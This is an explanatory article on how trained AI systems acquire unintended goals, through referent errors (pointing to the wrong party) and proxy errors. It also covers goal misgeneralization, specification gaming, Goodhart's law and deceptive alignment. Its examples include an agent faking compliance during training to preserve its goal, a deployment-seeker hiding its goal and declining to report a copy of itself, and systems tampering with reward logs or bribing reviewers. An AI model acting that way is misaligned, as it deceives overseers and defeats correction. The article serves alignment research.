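# Referent errors and proxy errors in learned goals

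## How training gives a system a goal

Referent errors and proxy errors are two ways a machine-learning system can come out of training with a goal its designers did not intend. In a referent error, the system learns to do whatever the wrong party wants. For example, the designers meant it to serve customers, but it follows the contractor who graded its answers. In a proxy error, the system learns to pursue some feature of the world that went along with success during training, such as a colour or a place on the screen. Either way, the system can behave perfectly throughout training, and the mistake shows only in a situation where the wrong goal and the right one call for different actions.

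Referent and proxy errors are possible because developers don't write a goal directly into a modern AI system. They choose a neural network with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), a set of situations for it to practise on, and a criterion for scoring its behaviour. A learning algorithm then changes the parameters step by step to raise the score. In reinforcement learning, where most of the examples below come from, the score is a reward for the system's actions.

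The *training objective* is the criterion by which training scores and changes the system, the *learned goal* is what the trained system steers towards, and the *intended target* is what the designers wanted it to pursue. Any two of these can differ. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the door happens to be red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. Finding out which requires a maze with a blue door and something red in another corner.

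### Training scores behaviour

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from that 2019 paper. Its name for the training objective is the base objective, and its name for the learned goal is the mesa-objective, a coinage meant as the opposite of "meta". Hubinger and colleagues had a particular sort of system in mind, one that searches through possible plans for those that rank high on an objective represented inside the system itself. Plenty of things serve a purpose without doing this. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person looked for a shape that would, while the cap looks for nothing. A trained network might be like the cap, a bundle of well-tuned reflexes, or it might run a search of its own. For the searching kind, two lines summarise how the two objectives relate:

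```
θ*  = argmax_θ  E[ O_base(π_θ) ],   where
π_θ = argmax_π  E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]
```

θ stands for the parameters, π for a policy (a rule for choosing actions), E for the average over the situations that come up, and argmax for "the choice that maximises what follows". The lower line describes the trained system, which, given its parameters, takes the actions that do best by its learned goal, O_mesa. The upper line describes training, which settles on the parameters whose resulting behaviour does best by the training objective, O_base. O_mesa does not appear in the upper line, so a learned goal affects the score only through the actions it leads to. Two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation therefore get the same score, even if they differ greatly in other situations.

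Training can fail to separate two goals even when the data contain the information needed to tell them apart. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent whose goal is button presses and an agent whose goal is lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The data indicate that the reward is for the light, since the two arrive together, ten seconds after the press. But the score depends on what the agent does, and both agents do the same thing, so this information doesn't help training separate them.

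The formula assumes that the system finds the best possible policy for its goal, which no real system does. A bad planner can score well with a goal that is very wrong. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. As long as the robot mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, it cleans well, but it stops once it learns that the dirt still exists. The formula also leaves out any pressure that training puts on the inside of a network. Many training methods do penalise large parameters, for example, but Hubinger and colleagues judged such pressure very coarse.

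A more recent essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, reaches much the same conclusion without assuming any inner search. It treats a "motivation" as a pattern of computation that favours actions expected to lead to some outcome, without claiming that the network contains anything structured like a goal. A pattern gains influence to the extent that its actions cause training to reinforce it. Very different motivations can be equally fit in this sense. A system that seeks reward for its own sake can score as well as one that wants long-term power and earns reward in order to get deployed, or one with a collection of narrow habits that together cover every training task. Which motivation emerges then depends on what the essay calls implicit priors, such as habits learned from human text or a preference for solutions that take fewer parameters to represent. The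 essay compares this to Bayesian inference, with fitness as the evidence. It also expects real systems to fall short of maximum fitness because developers do not optimise them hard enough, so scoring well makes a goal more likely but not certain.

### When capabilities carry over and the goal does not

The gap between the intended target and the learned goal has two parts. *Outer alignment* is the problem of getting the training objective to match the intended target, and *inner alignment* is the problem of getting the learned goal to match the training objective. The maze agent's tendency to head for red things is a failure of inner alignment, since the reward for reaching doors matched the intended target.

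Researchers have mostly studied such failures under the name *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) uses the term for an agent that earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one it trained on. In the paper's best-known example, an agent learned to fetch a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a video game, and kept running to the right when the coin was elsewhere.

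"Acting capably towards something" needs a test, because otherwise any failure could count. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes in the new environment. The first is that the agent was pursuing some reward function, and the second is that the path came from a "device", a rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low and the path's probability under the first explanation, p_agt(τ), is on average larger than its probability under the second, p_dev(τ). The test depends on prior guesses about which reward functions and devices are likely, and computing it is practical only in small settings, such as the gridworld (a simple world of squares) that Langosco and colleagues used.

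They also name two conditions that the failure requires. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of moves that fail in any new setting. Some proxy must also correlate with the intended objective during training but not afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, but the outcome still depends on the inductive biases of the network and the learning algorithm, which are their tendencies to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

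Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea from reinforcement learning to any learning system and drop the requirement that the system contain a goal. They require only that its behaviour in the new setting can be viewed as performing some other task well, and that it is capable of the intended task there, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform that task. Langosco and colleagues do not have this second condition. Shah, Varma and colleagues offer their definition of capability as provisional, but it helps to separate goal misgeneralization from a lack of skill.

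One example shows the difference between a failure of capability and goal misgeneralization. An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training it is often accompanied by an expert bot that visits them correctly, so it learns to follow the bot. If the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. If they replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoids obstacles as it follows the new bot, and it accumulates negative reward even though it can observe its past reward. It does far worse than an agent moving at random. Goal misgeneralization is usually considered the more worrying of the two failures because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong end.

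Ordinary improvements to an agent can also backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world changes and another of what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world would probably reduce mistakes. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

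*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both under every condition that occurs in training. It proves that if training could produce any agent that is fully capable under those conditions, and the second objective diverges badly from the first under some other condition, training may produce an agent that pursues the second objective there, even if the feedback was correct. The proof does not show how likely this is, and it assumes that training is indifferent between equally capable agents, which is not true of real training. The effect is still easy to produce in small game-playing agents. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents that did poorly on the true goal in levels where it differed from the proxy were still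 skilled enough to pursue the proxy.

### How a flawed reward differs

A system can also end up with an unintended goal because the reward was wrong. If a company rewards its chatbot for answers that raters like, and raters like flattery, then a chatbot that flatters has learned what it was trained to do. This is usually called specification gaming, and it is a failure of outer alignment. Shah and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization by whether the feedback is correct. In specification gaming, some of the feedback is incorrect, whereas goal misgeneralization can occur even when all of it is correct, because more than one goal fits it.

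When the feedback is correct but ambiguous, the intended goal ties with others for the highest score, and whether training finds it depends on inductive biases or luck. When the reward is flawed, some other goal scores higher than the intended one. *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of developers who want their system to follow instructions but sometimes give it a higher reward for disobeying them. Training then selects against the motivation the developers wanted, and more thorough training strengthens this pressure.

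It can be hard to tell whether a system's bad behavior comes from goal misgeneralization or from a faulty reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice in answer to a question about stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that most of its training questions were innocent ones, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" lead to the same behavior. That would make it goal misgeneralization. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had been inconsistent on such questions. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

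### Three ways to do well on the training objective

Suppose training is long and varied enough to rule out the easy mistakes, so the system does what the training objective calls for in every situation it meets. It must then have picked up the content of that objective, and Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

In *internalization*, the training objective becomes the system's own goal. Parameter updates adjust the learned goal until it agrees with the objective, and the system contains the goal's content from then on.

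With *corrigible alignment*, the system first forms a model of the training objective as part of its general picture of the world. Training then changes the system's goal to point to that model, so what the system pursues depends on what it knows about the objective. In AI safety, "corrigible" normally describes a system that tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to correct it. Hubinger and colleagues mean only that the system follows the training objective, and they add that this need not be what the programmers intended. If the objective rewards a rater's approval, a corrigibly aligned system pursues that approval, even when the rater is mistaken.

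With *deceptive alignment*, the system likewise has a model of the training objective, but it has a different goal. It does what the objective requires so that training won't change that goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a small grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, and the agent's goal is for corner B to be reached as often as possible. The task runs five times, and only the first two runs count as training. If the agent goes to B straight away, training rewrites its goal and B is reached only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, B is reached three times. The strategy makes sense only if the agent's goal extends past the next parameter update, the agent has some idea of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end at some point. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that all of this was speculation.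 There is now at least limited evidence of such behaviour in a real model. *The behavioral selection model* cites Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, as scheming in certain contexts on behalf of values such as animal welfare, though rarely in general.

A published talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, borrows a comparison from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris to explain three kinds of motivation. In the comparison, God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already wants what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows it to avoid going to hell. An observer who saw only their conduct could not tell them apart.

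Jesus and Luther both represent success in this picture, and each has a corresponding near miss. In a proxy error, the goal built into the system agrees with the training objective only in the training situations, like the goal of reaching red things. A system can also have a goal that, like Luther's, refers to something outside itself. If it refers to the wrong thing, that is a referent error. Both errors look the same as success during training.

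There is some reason to expect that the kind of error in a system's goal matters after training. Hubinger and colleagues note that a system with a fully built-in goal has no incentive to revise it when it learns more about the training objective, whereas a system whose goal is a pointer gets the content of its goal from that knowledge. A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues more broadly that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. The essay also says that its model leaves out what a system might come to want through reflection and deliberation, which could matter more than selection.

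## Referent errors: goals that point to the wrong thing

A new assistant in an office might have the simple aim of doing whatever the head of the office wants. She can't say on her first day what this will involve. She has to find out who the head is and what that person wants, and if the head has a change of mind, her work changes too. A trained system can have a goal of the same form, a *pointer goal*. It consists of a rule that picks something out of the system's world model (its internal picture of its surroundings) and the pursuit of whatever that thing wants, says or rewards. The thing that the rule picks out is the *referent*. A *fixed goal* has no such rule, because the system itself stores the goal's content:

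```
pointer goal:  choose the action that r(M) rates highest, given M
fixed goal:    choose the action that G rates highest, given M
```

M is the world model, r is the rule, r(M) is the referent, and G is a standard that the system stores. Learning about the world changes M, which can change which action looks best whether the system ranks its actions by r(M) or by G. Learning can also change the standard itself, but only if that standard is r(M).

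In a *referent error*, the rule picks out a candidate other than the intended target. A candidate is any target that would have called for the same rewarded behaviour in every training situation, so all candidates score the same in training. The system follows the wrong candidate accurately, even when that candidate changes. If the office assistant has mistaken the deputy for the head, she will serve the deputy well, and better as she gets to know the deputy.

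The definition includes following the referent accurately because a system can also have the right referent but false beliefs about it. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an AI that regards itself as a helpful assistant and tries to do what the user wants, but that training has led to believe the user wants whatever earns reward. It behaves much like a system that seeks reward. But its goal points to the user, so it might behave better if someone gave it convincing evidence that the user wants something else. The same evidence would do little to change a system with a referent error, because that system isn't trying to do what the user wants.

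"Referent error" and "proxy error" are not standard terms. Parts of the distinction appear in the literature, in discussions of what a pointer might refer to, which parts of the reward process a system might come to care about, and goals that stay the same when circumstances change.

### How a pointer can miss

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger lists several possible referents for a learned goal. He considers a system that knows more about its training than its crude early goals reflect, so replacing those goals with a pointer to that knowledge improves its score. The pointer still needs what he calls a ground truth, something that settles what the system should pursue. The system might learn to do whatever a particular computer has encoded in it, whatever a particular human says, whatever the human in a particular chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the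 company, says. These goals all agree as long as Bob sits in the chair and types his wishes into the computer. They differ when a visitor takes the chair, somebody changes what is stored on the computer, or Bob retires and the company has a new head.

An audience member asked Hubinger whether the right referent might simply be the reward signal. He replied that this could mean the mathematical value of the reward function or the state of the transistors that hold that value. He thought a system was unlikely to literally care about either, because it would usually need a complicated description to locate the reward signal in its surroundings, whereas its model of the world already includes humans. He also assumed that training would be thorough enough to separate the options. For instance, developers could change the bits in the computer while keeping the human's instructions the same, and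 see which one the system followed. This assumption is generous, and if it fails, the wrong referent can survive training.

His example of a simple pointer that goes wrong is a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother. If that is a human, it follows the human. It can learn a great deal about this human and become very good at following, but no amount of learning will make it follow its real mother instead. Even if it came to understand which bird had laid its egg, it would still care about the first thing it saw, because learning changes how it follows its referent but not the rule that chose the referent.

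Hubinger's duckling example has a basis in biology. *Back to basics*, a paper on the origins of attachment theory, recounts that from the 1930s on, the zoologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen watched young greylag goslings follow the first moving object around them. Real birds are somewhat more selective than Hubinger's duckling. *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity* (Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik, 2019) describes hatchlings as attracted to any moving stimulus of suitable size that they see during a sensitive period. Chicks also have inborn preferences for red, for things that move by themselves and for face-like patterns, according to *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*, so a hen is a more likely referent than a rolling stone. Chicks can still imprint on artificial objects, though. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reports that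 a chick that spends 15 minutes with a lit, rotating red box will prefer that box for at least two days.

### What lies between a wish and a reward

Between what designers want and the number that changes a system's parameters, there are several things a pointer could pick out. Starting from the machine, they are:

- the physical record of the reward, such as a number in a file
- the output of the reward function, whatever the file contains
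- the judgement of the grader, the person, program or model whose judgement produces the reward
- the text of the specification, the written instructions that the grader applies
- the intention of the designers who wrote the text

Ordinary accidents can make any two adjacent items on the list differ. A bug can corrupt the file after the function has produced its output. A human grader can click the wrong button, so the output doesn't match the judgement, or misread the instructions, so the judgement doesn't match the text. Badly drafted instructions may not match what their writers meant. The last item on the list is itself several targets, because the engineers, the company and the user may intend different things, and any of them may want something else a year later.

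A goal of getting reward could refer to several different things. Redwood Research points out that the reward a training algorithm uses to update the parameters can differ from the reward in the log. A system that cared about the number used for the update would exploit a bug that let it overwrite that number, even if the logged reward stayed low and its code failed the tests. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) expects systems that care about different parts of the reward process to behave very differently later. One might try to manipulate sensor readings, another the evaluations of humans or of a reward model, and a third the numbers in a database.

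Carlsmith also asks which version of the reward process a system might care about:

- *Actual or conditional reward.* Developers may use only some episodes (single runs of a task) for training. A system could care about the reward it will in fact receive, and might then try to get its episode chosen for training. Or it could care about the reward it would receive if the episode were chosen, which gives it no reason to do so.
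- *A fixed or a changeable process.* A system trained in 2023 could aim in 2024 at what the 2023 process would have rewarded. It would then gain nothing by tampering with the new process. Carlsmith thinks this less likely than a goal that tracks whatever process is in use, because continued training would penalise the system wherever the two processes disagreed.
- *A concrete or a hypothetical process.* A system could care about the output of physical machinery, which gives it a fairly clear incentive to interfere with that machinery. Or it could care about what some imagined panel of evaluators would think of its actions, and it's much less clear what this would lead it to do.

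He calls the whole subject extremely messy and asks for experiments in place of further speculation.

Some of these differences never matter. Hubinger notes in the talk that if two copies of the Bible are word for word the same, it makes no difference which one a believer consults. Pointing to the "wrong" copy is harmless until somebody changes one of them.

A system can also pass the usual test of inner alignment and still have a referent error. A system with a pointer to the training objective does what that objective calls for in every situation. The objective may differ from what the designers want only in situations that training never included. In that case, all the feedback in training was correct, but the system will follow the wrong standard when such a situation arises.

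A story by Shah and colleagues about a coding system shows how far the possible referents of a goal can diverge. Human programmers compare the system's proposed changes to a codebase and merge the good ones. Training gives the system the goal of having humans click the "merge" button. For a long time, the best way to achieve this is to write useful code. Then the system learns more about its own situation, hacks into financial systems, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click, so the contents of its proposals no longer matter. Shah and colleagues think the story is quite implausible as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. The system's goal can be described as pointing to the physical record of the reviewers' approval and leaving out their judgement.

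### A robot with four possible referents

Suppose a company trains a household robot to clean. After each session, a camera app photographs the room, scores it from 0 to 10 and writes the score to a log, and the training program reads the reward from the log. The owner also inspects the room and says whether she is satisfied. In every training session, the score is high and the owner is satisfied exactly when the room is clean. The robot ends up with a pointer goal whose referent could be what the owner wants (the intended target), the verdict she gives, the score the app computes, or the number in the log.

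The table shows what the robot would do under each candidate goal in an ordinary room and in three separating cases, where some of the candidates lead to different actions. In the first case, the robot could sweep the dirt under a rug, where neither the owner nor the camera would see it. In the second, a fault makes the camera mistake a dark floorboard for dirt, and the robot could hide the board under the bathroom mat, which would annoy the owner. In the third, someone has left the log open to editing. The table assumes that when two actions serve the goal equally well, the robot takes the quicker one.

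| Referent | Ordinary room | Dirt near a rug | Camera fault | Editable log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner wants | Clean it | Take the dirt away | Clean, leave the mat | Clean, leave the log |
| The owner's verdict | Clean it | Sweep it under the rug | Clean, leave the mat | Clean, leave the log |
| The app's score | Clean it | Sweep it under the rug | Clean, cover the board | Clean, leave the log |
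| The number in the log | Clean it | Sweep it under the rug | Clean, cover the board | Write in a 10, skip the cleaning |

Training scored only the "ordinary room" column, where every row has the same entry. No single separating case identifies the referent. A robot that hides dirt under the rug has missed the intended target, but it could be following any of the other three. If a robot leaves the log alone, that rules out only the log as its target. The company would also need the camera fault case to distinguish a robot that follows the owner's verdict from one that follows the app.

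Some cases are also more likely than others to come up by accident. Rugs are common, so a company that varied its training rooms would probably include one. The reward would not penalise hiding dirt under it, though, because the app can't detect that dirt either. An editable log might turn up only once, after training, because someone was careless.

Suppose the app's makers release an update that takes off points for shoes in the hallway. A robot that follows the app starts putting the shoes away, even if the owner likes them by the door. It does this without retraining, because it has found out that the app's standard changed. A robot with a fixed goal, such as bare floors, would carry on as before.

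### Seeking whatever training selects

Several of the candidates in the training process belong to a family that Redwood Research calls *fitness-seekers*. A fitness-seeker wants training to select it, or wants something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward. Redwood's essay doesn't use the vocabulary of pointers, but the goals it describes mostly have the form of one, because the system does whatever some part of the selection process favours and has to learn what that is.

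The familiar kind of reward-seeking AI seeks high reward on the current episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may not match a single conversation or task. If developers train an AI to check its own finished work and reward the checking separately, the checking is a new episode. The AI then gains nothing by covering up its earlier mistakes.

A second version cares only about the reinforcement of its current action. In basic reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens an action according to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that come after it:

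```
G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + ...
```

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1, with values below 1 making later rewards count for less. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. With no discounting (γ = 1), every action in the episode then has the same return, equal to that reward, so a system that seeks return on each action behaves just like one that seeks reward on the episode. Such training can't distinguish the two goals, so a system could learn either one. If rewards arrive at several points, or if the algorithm caps how far one update can shift an action's probability, the two goals can lead to different behavior.

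The third version wants to be the model that does the work after training, even if this means getting less reward. Suppose developers credibly offer a high reward for something harmful that would make them withdraw the model. A system that seeks reward on the episode accepts, while one that seeks deployment declines and keeps its goal hidden. The two may also differ when developers ask a model to monitor a copy of itself for misconduct. The reward-seeker reports the copy as long as it expects a reward for reporting. The deployment-seeker might stay quiet, since a report could get the model withdrawn.

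The choice of referent affects how much damage a system might do. Redwood Research thinks it is nearly impossible to seize power with a single action, so a system that cares only about its current action may be safer than one that cares about a whole episode. A system that treats its entire deployment as one long episode has much more room to act. Redwood presents all of these as idealised cases, expects real systems to have blurred mixtures of motives, and is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

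*Reward-seeking* is the more general term for acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) distinguishes it from metagaming, which is reasoning about oversight from outside the scenario the system has been given, because a system can think about its graders and then ignore what they prefer.

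### An agent that followed its partner

Shah and colleagues illustrated goal misgeneralization with an agent that followed an "anti-expert" from one wrong sphere to the next, failing because it accurately followed an outside guide. The agent came from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), in which the Cultural General Intelligence Team set out to build an agent that could learn a skill by watching someone else and remember it after that person had left.

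The correct order of the spheres was a cycle that changed from task to task, and nobody told the agent what it was. The agent earned +1 for each correct sphere and −1 for a wrong one. With n spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(n−1)!, since the reverse direction also counts. That is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. The expert bot disappeared at intervals so that the agent would have to remember the route. The agent earned nothing for following the bot, but the team added a term to the training objective that pushed the network to predict the bot's position, which directed its attention towards the bot from the start.

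To measure how much the agent relied on the bot, the team compared its scores with and without one:

```
CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E
```

E is the bot's score. The A terms are the agent's scores when the bot stays throughout (full), leaves halfway (half) or never appears (solo). An agent that ignores the bot gets a value near 0, one that only follows gets about 0.75, and one that follows and then remembers gets close to 1. In a small, unchanging world, the agent first learned to follow, then to remember. After that, the value fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because it had learned to find the right order by trying the spheres for itself. When the team made the worlds harder as the agent improved, it never learned to do this. Shah and colleagues tested an agent trained in these progressively harder worlds, so its reliance on a partner was partly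 due to the choice of training worlds.

The agent relied closely on its partner, a bot. Every task had two equally good routes, one the reverse of the other, and in 1,000 trials every full cycle that the agent completed correctly went in the direction the bot had shown. When the bot gave a correct demonstration for 900 steps and then started going wrong, the agent went wrong with it. When the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished, the agent continued along that route alone. In training, the bot had always known the right order, so "go where the partner goes" and "visit the spheres in the rewarded order" called for the same moves whenever the bot was there. With Shah and colleagues' anti-expert, which visited the spheres in a wrong order, the two goals called for different moves, and the agent followed its partner.

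The agent's behaviour looks like a referent error. The agent accurately tracks something outside itself and changes course when that thing does. But calling this a pointer goal is an interpretation. Shah and colleagues, who judge goals by behaviour alone, describe the unintended goal as imitating the demonstration. Imitation could come from a rule that picks out the partner and serves the partner's aims, but it could equally come from a fixed goal of staying near the partner and repeating its path.

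There is a little evidence that the agent did not copy the bot's every movement. Random noise in those movements was new to the agent, which had not met it in training, yet the agent could still work out and remember the best route until the noise passed 30%. It seems to have picked up which spheres the bot was visiting, and in what order. But the order of visits is still a feature of the bot's path. To find out whether the agent served its partner's aims, an experimenter would need a partner whose path doesn't match its aims, such as one that keeps trying to reach a certain sphere and failing. An agent that served the partner's aims would go to the sphere itself, while one that copied the path would also miss it.

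## Proxy errors: goals fixed on a correlate

A *proxy* is a feature that correlated with the intended target in training but is not the target itself. In a *proxy error*, training leaves a system with a fixed goal whose content is a proxy. The maze agent that heads for red things is an example, if the standard it stores is something like "be next to something red". Even if the agent later learned that doors earn the reward and that its designers care about doors, it would still pursue red things, because its standard refers only to redness.

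An office assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose that in her first week the head of the office was pleased whenever the desks were tidy, and she made tidy desks her goal. If a new head tells her they like clutter, she keeps tidying. An assistant who had mistaken the deputy for the head would at least change her work when the deputy's wishes changed.

A proxy goes along with success for some reason, and the reason largely determines what will break the link.

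### Three causal patterns

Hubinger and colleagues explain the link with a causal graph, a diagram that has a node for each feature of a task and an arrow from one node to another wherever raising the first raises the second. The learned goal is one node and the training objective is another. For a wrong goal to pass as the right one during training, the graph must contain some node X that raises both, directly or through other nodes. The system pushes X up because this serves its own goal, and the training objective rises too. X can be the learned goal itself, the training objective itself, or some third thing:

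```
side-effect alignment:    learned goal → training objective
instrumental alignment:   training objective → learned goal
common cause:             learned goal ← X → training objective
```

In *side-effect alignment*, the proxy causes success. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot scores well in training. If it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust back onto the floor so that it can sweep again. The same pattern holds for the agent that is rewarded when a lamp turns on but whose goal is to press the button that turns it on.

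In *instrumental alignment*, success at the intended task causes the proxy. For example, the robot's goal might be to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In the training rooms, the easiest way to get dust is to vacuum the floor, so the robot cleans well. When it later comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil. A deceptively aligned system also does what training rewards as a means to something else, but the dust robot does not need to know what training is or what it selects for, because vacuuming floors physically collects dust.

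A correlate and the intended goal can share a common cause without either one causing the other. Suppose a robot is meant to clean the floor, but its goal is the hum of the vacuum cleaner's motor. Running the machine across the floor produces both the hum and a clean floor. This robot might instead stand in a corner with the motor running, which would produce the hum but leave the rest of the floor dirty.

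A side-effect proxy fails when it stops causing success, or when the system can undo the success to repeat the proxy. An instrumental proxy fails when the system can get the proxy more easily from something other than success. A common-cause proxy fails when the system finds a way to raise it without raising X.

### Blurred goals and lucky mistakes

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish proxies from two other ways in which a system with the wrong goal can look right in training.

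In *approximate alignment*, the learned goal is the training objective with some error, because the network may not be able to represent the objective exactly. A robot might pursue cleanliness but treat every mess as equally bad, when its designers consider wine on the carpet worse than crumbs. Its choices will be slightly off in many rooms, including the training rooms. By contrast, the proxy goal of reaching red things is exactly right in every training maze but can be completely wrong in the next one. There is no sharp boundary between the two, since a large enough error amounts to a different goal.

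In *suboptimality alignment*, the system has a wrong goal but behaves well because of some defect in its reasoning. For example, a robot might aim to minimise the amount of stuff in existence but clean well because it believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. Hubinger and colleagues offer a second example that they consider more realistic. A system's goal might allow a simple strategy that its designers would like and a complicated one that they wouldn't. The system behaves well until it has run long enough to think of the complicated strategy, which can happen without any change in its surroundings.

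Suboptimality alignment differs from having a robust goal but poor skills. A robot that really aims at clean floors may knock over a vase by mistake. Better planning would reduce such mistakes, but it would make a suboptimality-aligned robot behave worse.

A system can have a proxy error and also be suboptimality aligned. If the training rooms contained no plants, the dust robot scored well because of its proxy goal alone. If they all had plants, it scored well with that goal only because it never noticed that soil counts as dust, and so hadn't worked out how best to achieve the goal.

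### Dust in the bag

The dust robot's goal can quickly turn from harmless to harmful, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the robot has 20 minutes. It can collect 10 g of dust a minute from the floor, which makes the room 1 point cleaner each minute. Or it can collect 50 g of soil a minute from a plant pot, but it spills enough to make the room 2 points dirtier each minute.

| Where the robot spends 20 minutes | Dust in the bag | Effect on the room |
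|---|---|---|
| Floor | 200 g | 20 points cleaner |
| Plant pot | 1,000 g | 40 points dirtier |

In a room with no plant, the robot can only choose how many minutes to spend on the floor. In t minutes it collects 10t grams of dust and makes the room t points cleaner, so the plan that collects the most dust also cleans best. Training in such rooms would give this robot the same rewards as one whose goal was a clean room.

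Now put a plant in the room. If the robot spends x minutes on the floor and the rest of its time at the pot, the totals are:

```
dust        = 10x + 50(20 − x) = 1,000 − 40x grams
cleanliness = x − 2(20 − x)    = 3x − 40 points
```

Each minute that the robot shifts from the floor to the pot adds 40 g of dust and lowers the room's score by 3 points, so the two measures now rank these plans in opposite orders. A robot that spends more than 6 minutes and 40 seconds at the pot leaves the room dirtier than it was at the start.

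The harm also depends on the robot's skill. A clumsy robot might spend only 5 minutes at the pot before tipping over, then clean the floor for the other 15. It collects 400 g and still leaves the room 5 points cleaner, so its owner might not notice the problem. The more capable robot leaves the room 40 points dirtier.

### Pressure and novelty

The dust robot can therefore fail in two ways. It can meet a situation that breaks the correlation, such as the first room with a plant. Or it can get better at pursuing its goal in the same rooms until the correlation no longer holds.

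The tendency of proxies to fail when optimised harder is usually called *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control purposes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises whenever a proxy and a goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates won't be the best players. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest version, in which a measure M equals the goal G plus an error ξ:

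```
M = G + ξ
```

The harder someone selects for high M, the more they select for high error ξ as well as high G. How much this matters depends on how often extreme errors occur. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero, then cases where M equals m have an average G of m/2, so selecting harder still improves G, but only half as much as it raises M. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, G and M become negatively correlated among the highest values of M. For the dust robot, a burst bag of flour in the pantry is an error of this kind. It yields more "dust" than any floor could, so a robot that searches the whole house for the richest source will choose the flour.

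*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because a careful decision-maker can use Bayesian statistics to discount a high score. That remedy works for someone who treats the measure as evidence about something else, but a system with a proxy error has the measure itself as its goal.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the world outside the range in which the correlation held. For example, vacuuming a carpet for twenty minutes cleans it, but vacuuming it for ten hours fills the bag with carpet fibres. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful, and tests on a weaker version may not reveal the problem.

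*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could affect a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers in place of a human. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting for its scores then produces longer answers that aren't any better. In the causal graphs of Hubinger and colleagues, instrumental and common-cause proxies can both fail this way because neither causes the goal. A side-effect proxy does cause the goal, so it is safer as long as that causal link holds.

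In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone exploits the proxy. In the standard case, people game a metric that an organisation uses to measure them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies the term to a trained system that manipulates its reward model. With a proxy error, the proxy is the system's goal, so it is outsiders who could exploit it. A neighbour who wanted the dust robot out of the way could lure it into the garage with a trail of flour.

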